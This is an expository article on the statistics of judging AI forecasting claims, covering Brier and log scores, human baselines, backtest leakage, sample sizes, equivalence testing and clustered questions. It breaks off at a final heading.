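# Statistical power and leakage in claims that language models forecast well

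## What a forecasting claim compares: questions, scores and baselines

Judgmental forecasting means putting probabilities on future events for which no ready statistical model exists, such as whether a ceasefire will hold, who will win an election, or whether a company will list its shares by March. People do this for a living, for prizes, and on prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also take a question and recent news, write out some reasoning, and give a percentage.

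Several research groups have reported that language models forecast about as well as people. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, cite three such papers from 2024 and argue that the tests behind such results are hard to trust. Bolder claims followed in 2026. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, judged humans and AIs to be in "a statistical dead heat", and the Forecasting Research Institute soon afterwards published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people certified by the firm Good Judgment for their record of unusually accurate forecasts. The strength of any such claim depends on the questions, the scoring and the human baseline.

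### One question, from writing to resolution

A forecasting question asks about a future event and comes with written rules for deciding the answer. For example, the forecasting website Metaculus asked, "Will Elon Musk attend the Super Bowl in 2025?" It put this question both to its "Pros", forecasters it selects and pays, and to bots, which are programs that pass a question to one or more language models and submit the resulting probability. Even for a question this simple, somebody must decide in advance what will count as evidence that Musk was in the stadium. Metaculus annuls some questions instead of deciding their answers, including 30 of the 327 in its spring 2026 bot tournament.

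Metaculus runs some bots, all with the same fixed prompt. The prompt contains the question, some background, the resolution rules, a summary of the news and today's date. It instructs the model to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to No and one that leads to Yes, and then to give a probability. Each bot does this five times and submits an aggregate. In spring 2026, the Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts.

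The Pros forecast a 78% chance that Musk would attend the Super Bowl, and the bots forecast 20%. One Pro pointed out that Musk had been attending many of the same events as Donald Trump. One bot's reasoning included the lack of public reports that Musk planned to go. Musk did not attend, so the question resolved No (a question "resolves" when its answer is settled).

Two scoring rules dominate the literature. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with Yes counted as 1 and No as 0, so lower is better. The Pros scored 0.78² = 0.61 and the bots 0.20² = 0.04. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. It is at most zero, and higher is better. The Pros gave No a probability of 22% and scored ln 0.22 = −1.51, while the bots gave it 80% and scored ln 0.80 = −0.22. The bots scored better under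 both rules on this question, although the Pros were well ahead over that quarter as a whole.

### Why these scores reward honest probabilities

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters who knew how they would be graded would start "playing the system" and forecast something other than what they expected. He wanted a rule that gave them no reason to. (His own version added up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his figures are twice today's.)

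The rule works for a reason that takes one line of algebra. Suppose an event has probability q and the forecaster states p. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is the forecaster's error, which is zero only when p equals q. The forecast can't change the other term, q(1 − q), because it measures the uncertainty of the event. So a forecaster who believes the probability is q expects to score best by reporting q. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule "strictly proper" when reporting one's true belief is the only way to get the best expected score, and shows that the Brier and logarithmic scores both qualify.

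Many reasonable-looking scoring rules do not make honesty the best strategy. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* takes the rule "your score is the probability you gave to what happened" and applies it to the chance of rolling a six. A forecaster who honestly says 17% expects a score of 0.72, but one who exaggerates and says 5% expects 0.80.

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the forecaster favored the outcome that occurred. It has a different flaw because it does not measure how strongly the forecaster favored that outcome. The table shows the expected scores of three forecasters for an event with an 80% chance of happening.

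| Stated probability | Expected accuracy | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected logarithmic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.80 | 0.244 | −0.68 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.160 | −0.50 |
| 99% | 0.80 | 0.196 | −0.93 |

Accuracy cannot distinguish the three. It also gives a high score to anyone who always answers No, because most questions on forecasting sites resolve No. Metaculus reports that 80% of the yes-or-no questions in its tournament for the second quarter of 2025 resolved No, so a bot that always answered No would have been 80% accurate on them.

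The two proper scores differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 on the logarithmic score if the event happens and loses a further 2.3 if it does not. If a 100% forecast is wrong, the logarithmic penalty is infinite, so Metaculus only accepts forecasts from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. The worst possible Brier score, by contrast, is 1. An overconfident model will therefore look worse on the logarithmic score than on the Brier score, and Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting both.

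They also recommend reporting calibration, which is whether events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Calibration is useful but a poor target, and they illustrate this with a papal conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about who will be chosen. Another gives five front-runners 10% each, including the eventual pope, and the other 95 cardinals 0.5% each. That forecaster is badly calibrated on this small set but far more useful, and has the better Brier score, at 0.0085 against 0.0099 (lower is better).

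### Why a raw score means little on its own

Whether a model's Brier score of 0.16 is impressive depends almost entirely on the questions. If a share b of them resolve Yes, a forecaster who knows only that share can forecast b every time and will average a score of b(1 − b). This is 0.25 when half the questions resolve Yes, 0.16 when 20% do, and 0.0475 when 5% do.

Real question sets differ by this much. About 20% of the yes-or-no questions in the second-quarter 2025 Metaculus tournament resolved Yes, against 33% in spring 2026. On the spring 2026 questions, a score of 0.16 would have shown real skill, since forecasting the base rate for every question would have scored 0.22. On the 2025 questions, forecasting 20% every time would have scored 0.16. Nobody knows the exact share in advance, but a rough guess can score almost as well. About 70% of questions on the main Metaculus site resolve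 No, and a forecaster who relied on that and gave 30% for every 2025 question would have scored 0.17.

Brier had seen the problem in his first example, where it rained on three of the ten occasions forecast. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21 on today's scale, while the actual forecaster scored 0.095. The gap between those scores shows the forecaster's skill.

Mixing easy and hard questions also distorts comparisons between forecasters. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions that are coin tosses and 50 about rare events with a 5% base rate. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin tosses, and averages about 0.125. Another knows only the base rate of the rare events but lowers the score on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15, and averages about 0.10. The second forecaster has the better average score, although a user who cares about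 rare disasters might prefer the first.

Adjusting for the base rate does not fully solve this, because two sets with the same share of Yes answers can differ in how predictable they are. If a share price is now far from a question's threshold, it is easier to forecast which side of the threshold the price will be on tomorrow than next year. Meteorologists often divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the largest improvement possible, which puts different sets on one scale. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such "skill scores" are generally not proper, and that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations.

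Serious claims therefore compare forecasters by the difference in their scores on the same questions. In the algebra above, when forecasters A and B answer the same question, the term q(1 − q) is in both expected scores and cancels, leaving (p_A − q)² − (p_B − q)², the difference between their squared distances from q. Metaculus takes the same kind of difference between logarithmic scores. Its head-to-head score is 100 × ln(p_A / p_B) if the question resolves Yes, and the same formula with the probabilities of No if it resolves No, so zero means equal accuracy. The Metaculus peer score averages these differences over everyone else who answered, so the same peer score indicates better forecasting against strong forecasters than against weak ones.

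### Baselines, from a coin toss to superforecasters

The weakest baseline is chance, which means answering 50% to every question. This earns a Brier score of exactly 0.25 on any set of yes-or-no questions. Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* reports that the bot built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did worse than chance and came last of 55 in the first Metaculus bot tournament, held in the third quarter of 2024. The next baseline is the base rate, which is much harder to beat on sets where most answers are No.

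Another baseline is the crowd forecast. On a prediction market, this is the market price, read as a probability. On Metaculus, it is the Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Crowd forecasts like these are hard to beat. Individual errors partly cancel in a median, and Metaculus notes that its Community Prediction has ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016. Crowd forecasts are also public, so a model with a search engine may find one and repeat it.

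The result of a comparison with "humans" can depend on which humans are used. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared models with two groups, survey respondents from the public and superforecasters, using each group's median forecast on each question. The best models did roughly as well as the public median and clearly worse than the superforecaster median.

The expert baselines are the Metaculus Pros and the superforecasters. These are separate groups, so a result against one does not carry over to the other. Metaculus picks its Pros for their record on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly. Comparisons usually use the median of each group's forecasts, and a model that could beat most members individually might still lose to that median.

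### Live evaluation and backtest

The sound way to run any of these comparisons is a live evaluation, in which researchers record forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes and then wait for the questions to resolve. The wait is a problem because some ForecastBench questions have resolution dates ten years away, and a model may be out of date by the time even a six-month question resolves. Experts are also expensive, so humans and models tend to answer few of the same questions.

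The alternative is a backtest, which uses events that have already resolved and tries to limit the model to information from before a chosen past date. It relies on the model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data are said to contain nothing. If a developer gives a cutoff of March 2025, an evaluator can collect questions that opened in April and resolved by autumn, restrict the model's searches to older pages, and score thousands of forecasts the same afternoon. The evaluator can repeat this for every new model, but Karger and colleagues point out that fixed question sets expire. By the time they wrote, the newest models had cutoffs later than January 2024, when the last questions in one prominent set had resolved.

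We can't be certain what a model knew in a backtest, because the outcome is already on record. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) states formally that a forecast made at time t is admissible only if it depends solely on information available before t. In a backtest, the outcome can reach the model through its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its search results or the way somebody chose the questions, all of which are forms of temporal leakage. A live evaluation prevents this leakage, provided that the answer is unknown when the forecast is submitted.

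The current debate relies mostly on two live evaluations. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, releases a new set of questions every two weeks, some taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and some generated from datasets such as share prices and counts of armed conflict. Karger and colleagues established its human baselines by having superforecasters and members of the public answer 200 of the 1,000 questions in the first set.

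The Metaculus bot tournaments began in 2024 and are now part of the programme described in Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026). The main tournament runs every four months and has several hundred questions. Ten Pros also forecast on about a hundred of those questions, and the bots cannot see their forecasts. Metaculus compares the Pros' combined forecast with the combined forecast of the ten bots that did best on the remaining questions.

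A hundred questions is a small sample. Had Musk gone to the Super Bowl, the bots' head-to-head score on that question would have been −136 instead of +129. A reversal of that size moves the average over 99 questions, the number in the spring 2026 comparison, by 2.7 points, more than twice that season's 1.25-point gap between the teams. A backtest can have far more questions, but their answers already exist. Evaluating any report that a model forecasts as well as experts therefore means asking whether luck could explain the result and whether the model could have known the answers.

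## How many resolved questions are needed when questions are independent

A perfect forecaster can score worse than an imperfect one by chance. If A always reports the true probability of an event and B is always off by 10 percentage points, MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, calculates that on events with a 50% chance, B will get the better average Brier score in 16% of contests with 100 questions and 2% of contests with 400. The same reasoning gives the number of questions a contest needs, assuming the questions are independent, meaning that one outcome carries no information about another. Real questions often share causes, so tests usually need more.

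### From one score difference to a sample size

Let t be the true probability, which A reports, and q the probability that B reports. Let X be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. B's Brier score minus A's is

D = (q − X)² − (t − X)² = q² − t² − 2(q − t)X.

Only X is random, with mean t and variance t(1 − t), so D has mean (q − t)² and standard deviation 2|q − t|√(t(1 − t)). If t is 50% and q is 60%, D is −0.09 when the event happens and +0.11 when it does not. A's advantage averages 0.01 per question, and the standard deviation is ten times that, 0.1.

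Averaging over n questions leaves the mean unchanged and divides the standard deviation by √n, which gives the standard error. A conventional two-sided test reports a difference when the average gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the forecasters are equally good, that happens 5% of the time. To pass the threshold in 80% of tests (statisticians call this "80% power"), the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in total. Setting (q − t)² equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

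n = 7.84 × 4t(1 − t) / (q − t)².

At t = 50%, detecting an error of 10 points takes 784 questions, and detecting an error of 5 points takes 3,136. Halving the error quadruples the number of questions needed because the average advantage is proportional to the square of the error, while the noise is proportional to the error itself.

These figures assume that B errs on every question. Many questions, such as whether a sepsis vaccine will exist by next month, are so easy that any two sensible forecasters will agree, and these add nothing to the difference between their scores. If B is off by 10 points on only a fifth of the questions and matches A on the rest, the test still needs about 784 questions where they differ, or about 4,000 in all.

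In practice, neither forecaster is perfect. If A reports a and B reports b, the mean of D becomes (b − t)² − (a − t)², and its standard deviation is 2|b − a|√(t(1 − t)). The mean depends on how much closer one forecaster is to the truth, while the standard deviation grows with their disagreement. For a given difference in accuracy, it therefore takes fewer questions to rank forecasters who make similar errors. Suppose the true probability is 50% and B forecasts 60%. If A forecasts 55%, about 350 questions are enough to show that A is better. If A forecasts 45%, A is just as accurate as before, but the test needs 3,136 questions because the forecasts now differ by 15 points instead of 5.

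Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) use the same formula in their power analysis for *Foresight Arena*, a benchmark that scores AI systems against prices on the prediction market Polymarket. They assume a typical disagreement of 15 points and events with a 50% chance. Under these assumptions, it takes about 350 forecasts to show that a system beats the market by 0.02 on the Brier score, about 1,400 for an edge of 0.01, and about 5,600 for an edge of 0.005. These figures are for a one-sided test, which looks only for an advantage over the market. A two-sided test would need about a quarter more forecasts. They also simulated a contest with 350 forecasts per system, in which three systems had information about the true probabilities that the market price lacked. Those three finished ahead by 0.003 to 0.005, but none of their leads was statistically significant.

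*Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, by a Metaculus employee, reached similar conclusions with the logarithmic score. Its simulation drew true probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 and compared a forecaster who knew them with others who made random errors. In contests of 50 questions, a forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect one 24% of the time. With 100 questions, even a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant in fewer than half of the simulated contests.

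### Why both forecasters should answer the same questions

All these sample sizes assume that A and B answer the same questions. Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that if they answer different questions, the variance of the gap between their scores is the sum of their individual variances. Sharing questions changes this variance by subtracting twice the covariance of their scores, which is usually positive because questions that are hard for one forecaster tend to be hard for the other.

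Using the same questions for both forecasters reduces the number needed especially sharply in forecasting, because a surprising outcome worsens both forecasters' scores. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, A reports them exactly, and B is 10 percentage points too high or too low. A test needs about 520 shared questions to detect the difference. If each forecaster gets a separate random set, each needs more than 6,000 questions, because luck in the questions and outcomes no longer affects both scores alike.

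In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) ran 12 versions of AI forecasting systems five times each on 400 resolved ForecastBench questions. Differences between questions accounted for 62.2% of the variation in scores, and differences between systems accounted for only 2.7%. The rest came from variation between runs and from different systems doing better on different questions.

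Murphy's results also show that comparing scores from different question sets can mislead. He used the Brier Index, a rescaled Brier score on which higher is better. His system scored 73.3 over two sets of questions and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 70.5, a gap of 2.8 points. But Grok had answered only the first set, which was harder. On that set Murphy's system scored 71.9, so half of the gap came from the difference in questions. The remaining 1.4 points were well within the range of chance.

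Studies of AI forecasting are starting to use paired comparison. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) drew 3,000 questions from more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket markets and compared each pair of models on the questions both had answered. It calculated error bars for the differences with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the questions at random and measures how much the average difference varies.

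Models also add noise, because the same prompt can produce a different forecast each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that on ordinary benchmarks this noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions, and that averaging it away made much smaller differences detectable. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, running each model ten times instead of once cuts the smallest detectable gap in accuracy from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5.

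Repeated runs help less in forecasting than in mathematics, where the right answer is fixed. An event with a 50% chance resolves only once, and more runs cannot average out the luck in that outcome. Evaluators also need to decide whether to average scores or forecasts. The average score of five runs estimates how well one run does. Scoring the average of the five forecasts measures a different and usually better forecaster, because the errors of individual runs partly cancel.

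### The smallest gap that a test can find

Evaluators often cannot choose the number of questions, because only so many have resolved. They can instead use the number they have to calculate the minimum detectable difference, which is the smallest true gap that the test would find with a stated probability. At the 80% probability used here, it equals 2.8 standard errors.

Evaluators normally estimate the standard error from the observed score differences, since nobody knows the true probabilities. Before the questions resolve, they can use an upper limit that MacKay derives. If δ is the root-mean-square difference between two forecasters' probabilities, the standard error of their average Brier difference is at most about δ/√n. The table uses this limit, so the true figures may be somewhat lower.

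| Shared questions | Minimum detectable Brier difference if forecasts differ by 10 points | The same if forecasts differ by 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.040 | 0.079 |
| 100 | 0.028 | 0.056 |
| 200 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| 500 | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| 3,000 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

A few hundred questions are enough when the gap is large. Karger and colleagues compared superforecasters with the best language model of 2024 on 200 shared questions and found a clear difference (p < 0.001). Nechepurenko and Shuvalov give the Brier scores as 0.096 for the superforecasters and 0.122 for the model, a gap of 0.026. As models improve and the gap narrows, more questions are needed. If the amount of disagreement stayed the same, a gap of 0.013 would need four times as many questions, and a gap of 0.0065 would need sixteen times as many.

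MacKay applied this reasoning to a contest he had won. His mathematics department ran a prediction tournament on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup, and he beat a colleague who had copied the bookmakers' odds by a margin of 0.002. Under his rule of thumb, the winner is almost certainly the best forecaster only if the margin is above 0.02, so he concluded that he had probably been lucky.

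An observed gap smaller than the minimum detectable difference can still be significant, but small tests miss many real gaps and exaggerate those they detect. With 100 questions and forecasts that differ by 10 points, an observed gap of 0.02 is just large enough to be significant. A true gap of 0.02 would produce a significant result only about half the time. If the true gap were 0.01, any significant result in the right direction would have to be at least about twice the true size.

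Leaderboards rarely show any of this. *evalci* (2026) re-analyzed a public comparison of language models and found that a third of the gaps between neighboring ranks were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Miller recommends that every evaluation report the number of questions, the standard error, the paired differences between models and the correlation of their scores. For forecasting, it would also help to report how much the models' forecasts differ, because this largely determines the noise.

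Live leaderboards have a further problem, which is that people can check them repeatedly. ForecastBench, for example, updates its scores nightly. Someone who checks every night and announces a winner as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level will have a false positive rate far above 5%. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021) develops tests that remain valid when people look repeatedly and stop whenever they like. It is simpler to fix the number of questions, or the closing date, in advance.

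### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equally good"

Claims that AI matches human experts often rest on a test that found no difference. The Forecasting Research Institute reported a one-sided p-value of 0.41 when comparing a system from Cassi AI with superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in that direction 41% of the time. The institute correctly wrote that it could not reject equal accuracy. But the p-value only compares the observed gap with the standard error, so a value of 0.41 can come from two forecasters of equal skill or from two very unequal ones who have answered too few questions.

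*AI forecasting in 2026* lists the head-to-head scores from Metaculus' comparisons of the best bots with the Pros, where a negative score means that the bots did worse. The score was −8.9 in the fourth quarter of 2024, which was not significant (p = 0.079), and −17.7 in the next quarter, which was (p = 0.001). The first result was not good evidence that the bots equalled the Pros, because its 95% confidence interval ran from −18.8 to 1.0, which includes the next quarter's score.

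The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the two forecasters differ by a meaningful amount. The evaluator first fixes a margin M, the largest gap that would not matter in practice, and then runs two tests, one to rule out that the model is worse by M or more and one to rule out that it is better by M or more. If both succeed at the 5% level, the evaluator can claim that the two forecasters are equal to within M. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −M and M.

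If the true gap is zero, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of passing is

n ≈ (1.645 + 1.282)² × variance / M² ≈ 8.6 × variance / M².

Here, 1.645 is the threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level, and 1.282 allows a 10% chance of failure on each side. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and a margin of 0.01, the test needs about 860 questions if the forecasters are exactly equal, and about 2,500 if the true gap is 0.005, which is still inside the margin. An evaluator who wants to show only that the model is at most 0.01 worse than the experts can drop one of the two tests, and then needs about 620 questions if the true gap is zero.

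The choice of margin matters as much as the number of questions. A margin of 0.01 equals the penalty for being wrong by 10 points on every question, so an evaluator who used it could call a forecaster with that error "equal" to a perfect one. A margin of 0.0025 corresponds to an error of 5 points on every question and, with the same standard deviation, requires about 13,700 questions. The margin has to be published beforehand, because an evaluator could otherwise widen it after seeing the results until the forecasters counted as "equal". *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes its equivalence bounds in advance when testing whether a model's behavior has changed, and checks the method on two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero.

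### When a few questions decide the result

These formulas treat the average score difference as roughly normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when most differences are tiny and a few are very large. Murphy found this pattern in 113 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus' bot tournament for the second quarter of 2025, where most questions were very easy and a small number of hard ones accounted for the differences between systems. A test on 113 such questions may provide only as much information as a test on far fewer contested ones.

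The logarithmic score makes the problem worse. Suppose 100 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening. A correctly gives each of them 1%, and B gives each 0.1%. As in the earlier comparison of 99% and 99.9%, B gains 0.009 on A every time an event fails to happen and loses 2.3 every time one does. A is the better forecaster and will win in the long run. But there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, in which case B wins on every question by the same small amount. The differences then have no variance, so the estimated standard error is zero. A standard test would make B's superiority look certain, and nobody could tell from the data that the rare large losses are missing.

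Rank-based tests, such as the commonly used Wilcoxon signed-rank test, do not solve this. They reduce the influence of extreme values by replacing each difference with its rank, but in this example the extreme values are the evidence against B. Even if one event happened, B would have done better on 99 of the 100 questions, and the rank test would favor B.

The Brier score limits how much any one question can affect the gap between forecasters, because no single difference can exceed 1, but a few questions can still account for most of the gap. An evaluator can check for this by removing the five questions with the largest differences and recomputing the gap. If the ranking changes, the result depends on those five. Removing them permanently would be a mistake, however, since they may be the only questions on which the forecasters showed a difference in skill.

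### Errors in the answers

Paleka and colleagues point out that the supply of questions for reaching these sample sizes is smaller than it looks. Users of the play-money market Manifold produced between 1,000 and 6,000 questions a month in the second half of 2024, but some were personal questions such as "Will I lift weights today?", and in every month more than half attracted fewer than 12 forecasters. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) therefore use language models to write questions and decide their answers. Earlier automated sets relied on recurring data such as weather and share prices, which made it easy to produce thousands of questions but limited their variety.

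Automatic resolution is sometimes wrong. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for an earlier system that looked up answers with an AI search engine, and they note that Polymarket has repeatedly resolved questions wrongly or controversially. One wrong answer changes the Brier difference between two forecasters by twice the distance between their forecasts. If one forecaster said 2% and the other 20%, the change is 0.36. In a test with 100 questions, three such errors in the same direction would move the average gap by about 0.011, which is larger than many of the differences at issue.

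Random errors in the recorded answers also favor cautious forecasters, and adding questions does not remove this bias. Suppose a share η of answers is wrong, regardless of the question. An event with true probability t is then recorded as Yes with probability η + (1 − 2η)t. With 3% errors, an event with a 1% chance of happening has a 3.9% chance of being recorded as Yes. Both the Brier and the logarithmic score are best on average when the forecast equals the probability of a recorded Yes, so a forecaster who says 4% will on average beat one who correctly says 1%.

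Paleka and colleagues work out the effect on the logarithmic score for a simple case, in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Written as a penalty, so that lower is better, the score of a forecaster who reports the true probabilities averages ½ + η. Now suppose the forecaster "clamps" the forecasts, raising any below c to c and lowering any above 1 − c to 1 − c. The expected penalty becomes

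½ + η − c(1 + 2η) − ln(1 − c).

This is lowest when c = 2η/(1 + 2η). Clamping at that value improves the score by 2η − ln(1 + 2η), which is positive whenever there are any errors. With 1% errors, the best forecaster never goes below 2% or above 98%. With 5% errors, the limits are about 9% and 91%.

The average gain is small in this example, at 0.005 out of a penalty of 0.55 when 5% of answers are wrong, but few of the true probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Real question sets contain many near-certain questions, where a single wrong answer can hurt a confident forecaster's score more than dozens of correct ones help it. Murphy's system already limits its submitted forecasts to between 2% and 98%. If the human experts in a comparison don't limit theirs, errors in the answers will tend to favor the AI.

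Evaluators can reduce the problem by having people check the recorded answers before anyone calculates a score. An error does more damage when the forecasters disagree more, so the checkers should start with the questions where the forecasts differ most, whichever forecaster the recorded answer favors.

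## Correlated outcomes and the selection of winners

*Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026), a study of inside information on Polymarket, includes a sample of 32 markets that come from only 8 events. In 2026, one event between the United States and Venezuela drove the outcomes of 12 of these markets, and one between the United States and Iran drove another 6. Anyone who treats the 32 markets as independent will calculate error bars that are too narrow. Error bars also mislead when someone picks the best of many forecasters after seeing the scores, because the winner has probably been lucky.

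### What 500 related questions are worth

A group of related questions is a cluster. Let D be the difference between two forecasters' scores on a question, with variance σ². The intra-cluster correlation r is the correlation between the values of D on two questions from the same cluster. In a cluster of m questions, the total score difference has variance

mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)r].

If the questions were independent, the variance would be only mσ². Statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective number of questions, the number of independent questions that would give the same precision.

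Suppose a test has 500 questions in 25 clusters of 20, and r is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 500 questions provide as much information as about 172 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √2.9, or about 1.7. If the forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, the minimum detectable difference in Brier score rises from 0.025 to 0.043.

Writing more questions about the same 25 topics helps little. As m increases, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 25/r, which is 250 here.

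| Clusters | Questions per cluster | Total questions | Effective number if r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 500 | 172 |
| 25 | 40 | 1,000 | 204 |
| 25 | 200 | 5,000 | 239 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 345 |

Real clusters differ in size, and large ones reduce the effective sample size further. If r were 1 within each of the 8 Polymarket cases, the 32 markets would be equivalent to fewer than 5 independent ones, because one case accounts for 12 of them.

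### Correlated outcomes and correlated score differences

Correlation between outcomes matters only if it makes the score differences correlate. If A forecasts a and B forecasts b, the outcome X affects B's Brier score minus A's only through the term −2(b − a)X. For given forecasts, the covariance between the score differences on questions 1 and 2 is therefore

4(b₁ − a₁)(b₂ − a₂) × Cov(X₁, X₂).

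Suppose the same national swing affects 20 Senate races. If A and B give the same forecast in every race, their scores are identical and the correlation between results doesn't affect the comparison. If B gives the Republican a higher chance than A does in every race, the product (b₁ − a₁)(b₂ − a₂) is positive for every pair of races, and one swing can decide who scores better on most of the 20. If B is higher in ten races and lower in the other ten, much of the effect cancels. The problem is worst when the forecasters disagree about the shared cause, which here is the national swing.

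Score differences can also correlate when outcomes are independent. If B knows more than A about Latin America, B will tend to outscore A on every question about that region. A language model that misreads a question template will tend to score worse on every question that uses it.

Elections and wars are the most obvious shared causes. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a system asked in September 2024 to forecast events in 2025. Many of its questions, such as whether the US government will resume collecting student loan payments, depend on who wins the presidential election.

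Questions about the same data series at different dates also have correlated outcomes. If a share price follows a random walk with no trend, "Will it be higher in 30 days?" and "Will it be higher in 90 days?" have a 70% chance of resolving the same way, compared with 50% if they were independent.

When many questions share a template, one event can decide many of their answers. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a count of 6,402 ForecastBench questions. Of these, 3,220 came from ACLED, a database of armed conflict, and all 3,220 used one of two templates. The more common kind of template asks whether a quantity will be higher on one date than on another. 509 questions asked whether a share price would rise, and a general fall in the market would make many of those answers No. Another 52 asked whether the temperature at a French weather station would be higher on a later date, and one heatwave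 can cover most of France and so affect many of those answers.

Anything unusual about a period can affect many of the questions drawn from it. Paleka and colleagues point out that an event like the COVID-19 pandemic would affect almost every question of practical interest.

### Resampling whole clusters

Miller gives a formula for the standard error that does not require an estimate of r. The analyst subtracts the average difference from each D, adds up the results within each cluster, squares the cluster totals and adds the squares. The standard error is the square root of this sum, divided by the number of questions.

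Miller applied the single-model version of this formula to MGSM, a mathematics test of 250 problems, each given in ten languages. The standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one, which implies a design effect of about 3.5, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much information as 700 independent ones. The design effect is often smaller in a comparison of two models, because any difficulty they share cancels out.

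Alternatively, the cluster bootstrap resamples whole clusters instead of single questions. The analyst draws clusters at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data. A cluster drawn twice contributes all its questions twice. The analyst repeats this thousands of times, computes the average score difference in each sample, and takes the middle 95% of those averages as the confidence interval.

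*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) applies this method to 1,646 resolved ForecastBench market questions, grouped by source and month. With four sources and 25 months, there are at most 100 clusters. The paper also reports minimum detectable differences, calculated from the clustered standard errors. One group of tests measured how the gap between two models changed across a date. Their minimum detectable differences ranged from 0.046 to 0.098 on the Brier scale, so they would miss many differences that matter.

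The interval depends on how the analyst defines the clusters. Grouping by source and month puts a Polymarket question and a Metaculus question about the same war into different clusters, and it treats June questions as independent of July questions. Grouping by event avoids both problems, but someone has to judge which questions share an event. Larger clusters capture more of the correlation but leave fewer clusters, and bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow when there are only a few.

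Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, estimated how closely the scores of five variants of one model move together on a pair of benchmarks. The correlation doubled from 0.46 to 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects in one of the benchmarks instead of individual questions. An evaluator should therefore choose what to resample before seeing the results, and report whether other reasonable choices would change the conclusion.

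### Why separate forecast dates matter more than extra questions

If all the forecasts have the same date, no statistical method can estimate from them how much the result would vary between dates. A bootstrap that resamples by date has only one cluster to draw, so every sample is a copy of the original data and the standard error is zero.

Even a slight correlation among all questions with the same forecast date can greatly reduce the effective sample size. If the correlation r is 0.02, 1,000 questions from one date provide only as much information as 48 independent questions, and adding more questions from that date can never raise the equivalent above 50. A hundred questions from each of ten independent dates would be equivalent to 336 independent questions.

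A general tendency to favor No could produce such a correlation. Suppose B's forecasts are always 5 percentage points below A's, and the share of questions resolving Yes rises from 20% to 33%, as it did between the Metaculus tournaments of the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. If A's average forecast stays the same, the rise moves the average Brier difference by 2 × 0.05 × 0.13 = 0.013 in A's favor. The choice of questions may explain some of the rise, but an unusually eventful quarter would have the same effect, and adding more questions from that quarter would not remove it.

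Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters on several separate periods, each with its own forecast date. Changing only the resolution dates is not enough, because forecasts made in September 2024 about March 2025 and about October 2025 all depend on the same election. The forecast dates also need to be far enough apart, because a long war can influence the answers in many consecutive ForecastBench question sets.

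In comparisons of human and AI forecasters, the human forecasts often come from the fewest dates. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that superforecasters answered a fixed set of ForecastBench questions once, in mid-2024, while AI systems are now answering different ones. Good Judgment has an interest in how its superforecasters compare, but its objection is sound because new AI forecasts cannot show how well the superforecasters would have done in another period.

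### Betting on a shared event

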